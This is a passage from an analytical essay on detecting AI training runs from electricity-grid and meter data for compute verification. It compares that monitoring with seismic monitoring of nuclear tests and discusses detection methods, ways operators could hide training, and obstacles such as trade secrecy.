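In a large training run, thousands of chips each take a share of a small batch of data and use it to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next batch until that exchange is complete. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that a chip's power draw can be close to its rated maximum while it calculates and close to its idle level while it communicates.

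Machines in an ordinary data centre are busy at different times, so the changes in their power use largely cancel out. During training these changes add up, and the total swing in power grows with the number of chips. This swing can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre, and Choukse and colleagues expect hundreds for the largest jobs. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use an average drop of 30 percent in their model, which would be 30 MW for a 100 MW cluster.

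In the Microsoft recording, from racks of NVIDIA H100 chips, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings per second. Some jobs fluctuate more slowly, with tens of seconds between swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 hertz, within the high-power part of each cycle.

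Longer drops in power demand come at less regular intervals. The chips may be nearly idle while the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a fault. If a fault stops the job, the power demand of all the chips falls at once and stays low until the job restarts.

### Who has the recordings

Grid operators and utilities already own instruments fast enough to record this rhythm. Their synchrophasors, which stamp each electrical reading with a precise time, commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. The public sees very little of what they record:

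| Who records | Where and how often | What the public gets | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities and grid operators, with synchrophasors | Grid side of the site's connection or beyond, 30 or 60 times a second | Papers and summaries of selected events | The continuous recordings |
| Utilities and grid operators, for scheduling | Over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes | Regional demand, typically every five minutes or every hour | Individual customers' demand |
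| Regulators | After a disturbance, from the companies involved | The size, date and rough area of the loss | Usually the sites' names and the recordings |
| Household-sensor companies | Homes at various distances, fast enough to see the shape of the voltage wave | Occasional analyses | The individual readings |

Regional totals are far too slow to show training. An instrument that averages over τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

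|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a swing that repeats about once a second and readings averaged over five minutes, this factor is at most about 0.001. A 30 MW swing would shrink to about 30 kW, in a total of many thousands of megawatts.

The fast recordings contain much more information. Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's many data centres, noticed power swings after outages and at first took them for grid instability. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents, reports that a year of synchrophasor data traced the swings to a computing load cycling up and down about 0.4 times a second. So a utility can detect a computing load's cycles from its own side of the meter.

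That rhythm is in the range for training, but the review does not say that the computers were training a model. Ko and Zhu give 0.3 to 0.7 hertz for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The chips' power controllers are a less likely cause. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured a controller oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz on one NVIDIA A100, but expect such oscillations to partly cancel out across many chips.

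Regulators and grid operators publish more about sudden losses of load. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power for hours. The area had three more such events, of about 540 to 1,800 MW, by June 2025. In the largest so far, on 22 July 2026, a single fault caused about 3,800 MW of load to disconnect from the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, presented an account of it the following month.

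These reports reveal little about computing, because the data centres' protective equipment was reacting to the grid. Many sites switch to backup power after a set number of voltage dips, whatever the chips are doing. Cheerla and Yogarathnam add that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical from the grid side, so a crashed training run would be hard to recognize. In Texas, 28 of the 32 losses of 100 MW or more since January 2023 involved cryptocurrency mining.

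A change in demand affects the frequency across a whole connected grid, and a sensor in any wall outlet can measure it. In the July 2026 event, the loss of 3,800 MW of demand raised the frequency to 60.092 hertz, compared with the normal 60. In proportion, a 30 MW swing would shift it by about 0.0007 hertz, and in practice by less, because the swing reverses before the grid has fully responded. Ordinary changes in supply and demand constantly move the frequency more than that. Even a clear signal would not show which site was responsible.

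Power swings from AI training could carry farther if their rhythm were close to one of the grid's natural frequencies. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off a large oscillation with a driving force of only about 200 MW, and the oscillation stopped only when the plant went out of service.

Voltage is a more local measurement. Choukse and colleagues note that rapid power swings can make lights flicker, so a sensor in a house near a large site might detect the rhythm of these swings. In 2024, Bloomberg analysed distortion of the 60-hertz voltage wave near US data centres, using readings from household sensors run by Whisker Labs, an American company. Power supplies can distort the wave whether the chips they feed are training a model or answering questions, so distortion may indicate a data centre but is poor evidence of a training run.

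### Can a meter tell training from other computing?

In the closest test so far, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute readings from a data centre's power meter. The main job, which took up 90 percent of the computing load, was one large training run in half of the readings and a service answering users' requests in the other half. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the remaining 10 percent in both.

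Training produces a peak in the frequency spectrum, but the peak moves as chips heat up or wait for a slow one. The detector therefore cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for a path through them that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far. Its score is

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − Σ|Δk|]

where N is the number of frames and the maximum is over all possible paths. L is the logarithm of the power at the path's frequency, relative to the median for that frame, and Δk is the number of 0.0625-hertz steps that the path moves between frames.

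The detector identified at least 96 percent of the training runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the inference recordings. A simpler test for a fixed peak detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it varied by 0.4 hertz. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

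Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding a training run. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid a large share of the recordings. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87 percent of the runs. When they trained a small real model this way, it needed 93 percent more data and computing to reach the same performance.

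False alarms are a bigger weakness, because the method detects a rhythm in electricity use rather than training itself. The team simulated five loads that involved no training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and user requests arriving in regular bursts. Three classifiers each labelled every load as training at least 97 percent of the time.

The detector could also miss some large runs. It searches from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, or cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Choukse and colleagues report jobs with much slower swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes cycles of one to ten seconds. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

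All these results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the team built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They plan a test with real chips and an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

Tests on real chips have identified workloads accurately, but from much closer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead read the chips'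 own counters once a second, which the operator controls and could falsify. They reached about 98 percent accuracy, but only 43 percent against the hardest disguise.

Knowing that a site is training AI would not show how much training it is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this question in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), using measurements on A100 chips. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden computing. They found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. The theoretical limit was 116 percent, which can exceed 100 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

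If the 41 percent figure also held for H100s, the operator of a 300 MW site could hide roughly 2.5×10^26 operations in 90 days, which is above the 10^26 threshold discussed earlier. A verifier with much greater access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, could reduce the share that could be hidden to about 6 percent.

### What the P/S ratio needed first

Seismologists came to trust the P/S ratio because it worked on events whose nature they already knew, even though they can't fully explain why it works. With AI training, engineers understand what causes the rhythm in its power use, but outsiders have no collection of labelled recordings to test a detector on.

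The equivalent of seismic reference events would be meter recordings from several sites where an independent observer knew what the chips were doing each hour. The recordings would have to include inference, fine-tuning, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Measurements taken farther out on the grid would also require examples from other industries for comparison. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centres to steel mills, with their "very fast, very large ramps".

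Testing a threshold at one data centre would not be enough, because data centres differ in their chips, cooling and power equipment, and the threshold could easily fail at another. In the dispute over North Korea's 2010 event, a rule that worked at one Chinese station misclassified two of four explosions at a nearby array. The scale of a training job also matters, because it partly determines the length of a training cycle. Size was similarly important for the P/S ratio in the Kara Sea case.

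A suspect could also contaminate the reference recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one H200 for 23.4 hours and built a detector that learned only from permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without increasing false alarms. This risk is smaller in seismology because no government supplies the earthquakes used for comparison.

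Even a low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work. At 1 percent per five-minute reading, each site would produce about three false alarms a day. The day-long test had a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would still mean about one false alarm a day across China's more than 1,000 data centres.

### Batteries, generators and closed records

Operators are already weakening the signal to protect the power grid, rather than to conceal training. Repeated swings in demand can damage generators, and NVIDIA notes that power stations may need 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. Southern Company, an American utility group, limits a site's power fluctuations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which covers most of the frequency range produced by training.

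One solution is to keep the chips busy during the pauses. Microsoft tried this with software that runs extra matrix multiplications, and Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach on real training jobs. NVIDIA's GB200 chips can also hold a minimum power draw of up to 90 percent of the rated level. Brief peaks still reach 110 percent, so power can still vary by 20 percent of that level. In a simulation based on Microsoft's recording of a training job, the 90 percent setting used 10.5 percent more energy. Oracle puts the working life of this built-in feature at only one to two years, while Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable for a chip that normally lasts five years.

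Batteries pose a harder problem for an observer. They can smooth the power draw by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while the chips calculate, with little wasted energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes energy storage in its newer equipment.

Partial smoothing may not hide a training run. In the simulations, a filter that removed half the swing around the training rhythm hardly affected detection, and one that removed 90 percent or more near the middle of the range roughly halved detection. A battery large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signal at the site's meter. A second meter between the battery and the chips would still pick it up, but only someone with access to the site could install one. A data-centre operator can install a battery openly and cite the utility's rules, whereas a nuclear tester has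 to dig a decoupling cavity in secret.

A site with its own power station may not use the grid at all, in which case no utility or household sensor would detect its computing. If the site keeps a grid connection, some of the fast swings in its power demand may still reach the grid, because turbines cannot respond instantly to every change.

Mixed workloads are a smaller obstacle to detection than changes in how models are trained. The simulated detector identified every run even when the main training job's share of the load fell to 20 percent, although the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. In a separate simulation, classifiers detected training runs when unrelated work took up half the load. But much of the work of generating artificial data and teaching models to reason consists of producing text, as a chatbot does. This work could be mistaken for inference in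 meter readings, even though it counts towards training compute.

Trade secrecy is an obstacle even where the recordings exist. Ko and Zhu found no public measurements from the newest sites, and companies have good commercial reasons not to reveal when they start and stop training. A utility could run the detector itself and publish one score a day, or release the recordings after a delay. With only a daily score, outsiders would have to trust the utility's calculation, whereas much of the value of open seismic data comes from letting outsiders do the analysis themselves.

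Electricity measurements would not help much with China. A station in Kazakhstan can record a Chinese nuclear test because rock carries the waves across the border, but a neighbour's electrical instruments are useful only if the two grids are directly connected. A visitor to China could measure the grid's frequency from a hotel outlet, but the signal from AI training would probably be too faint and would not identify the site.

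Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to tell workloads apart by power use against a determined government, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns a tamper-evident meter at the site. Much like a treaty station on a suspect's territory, such a meter would need the host's consent, so a secret data centre would not have a meter.
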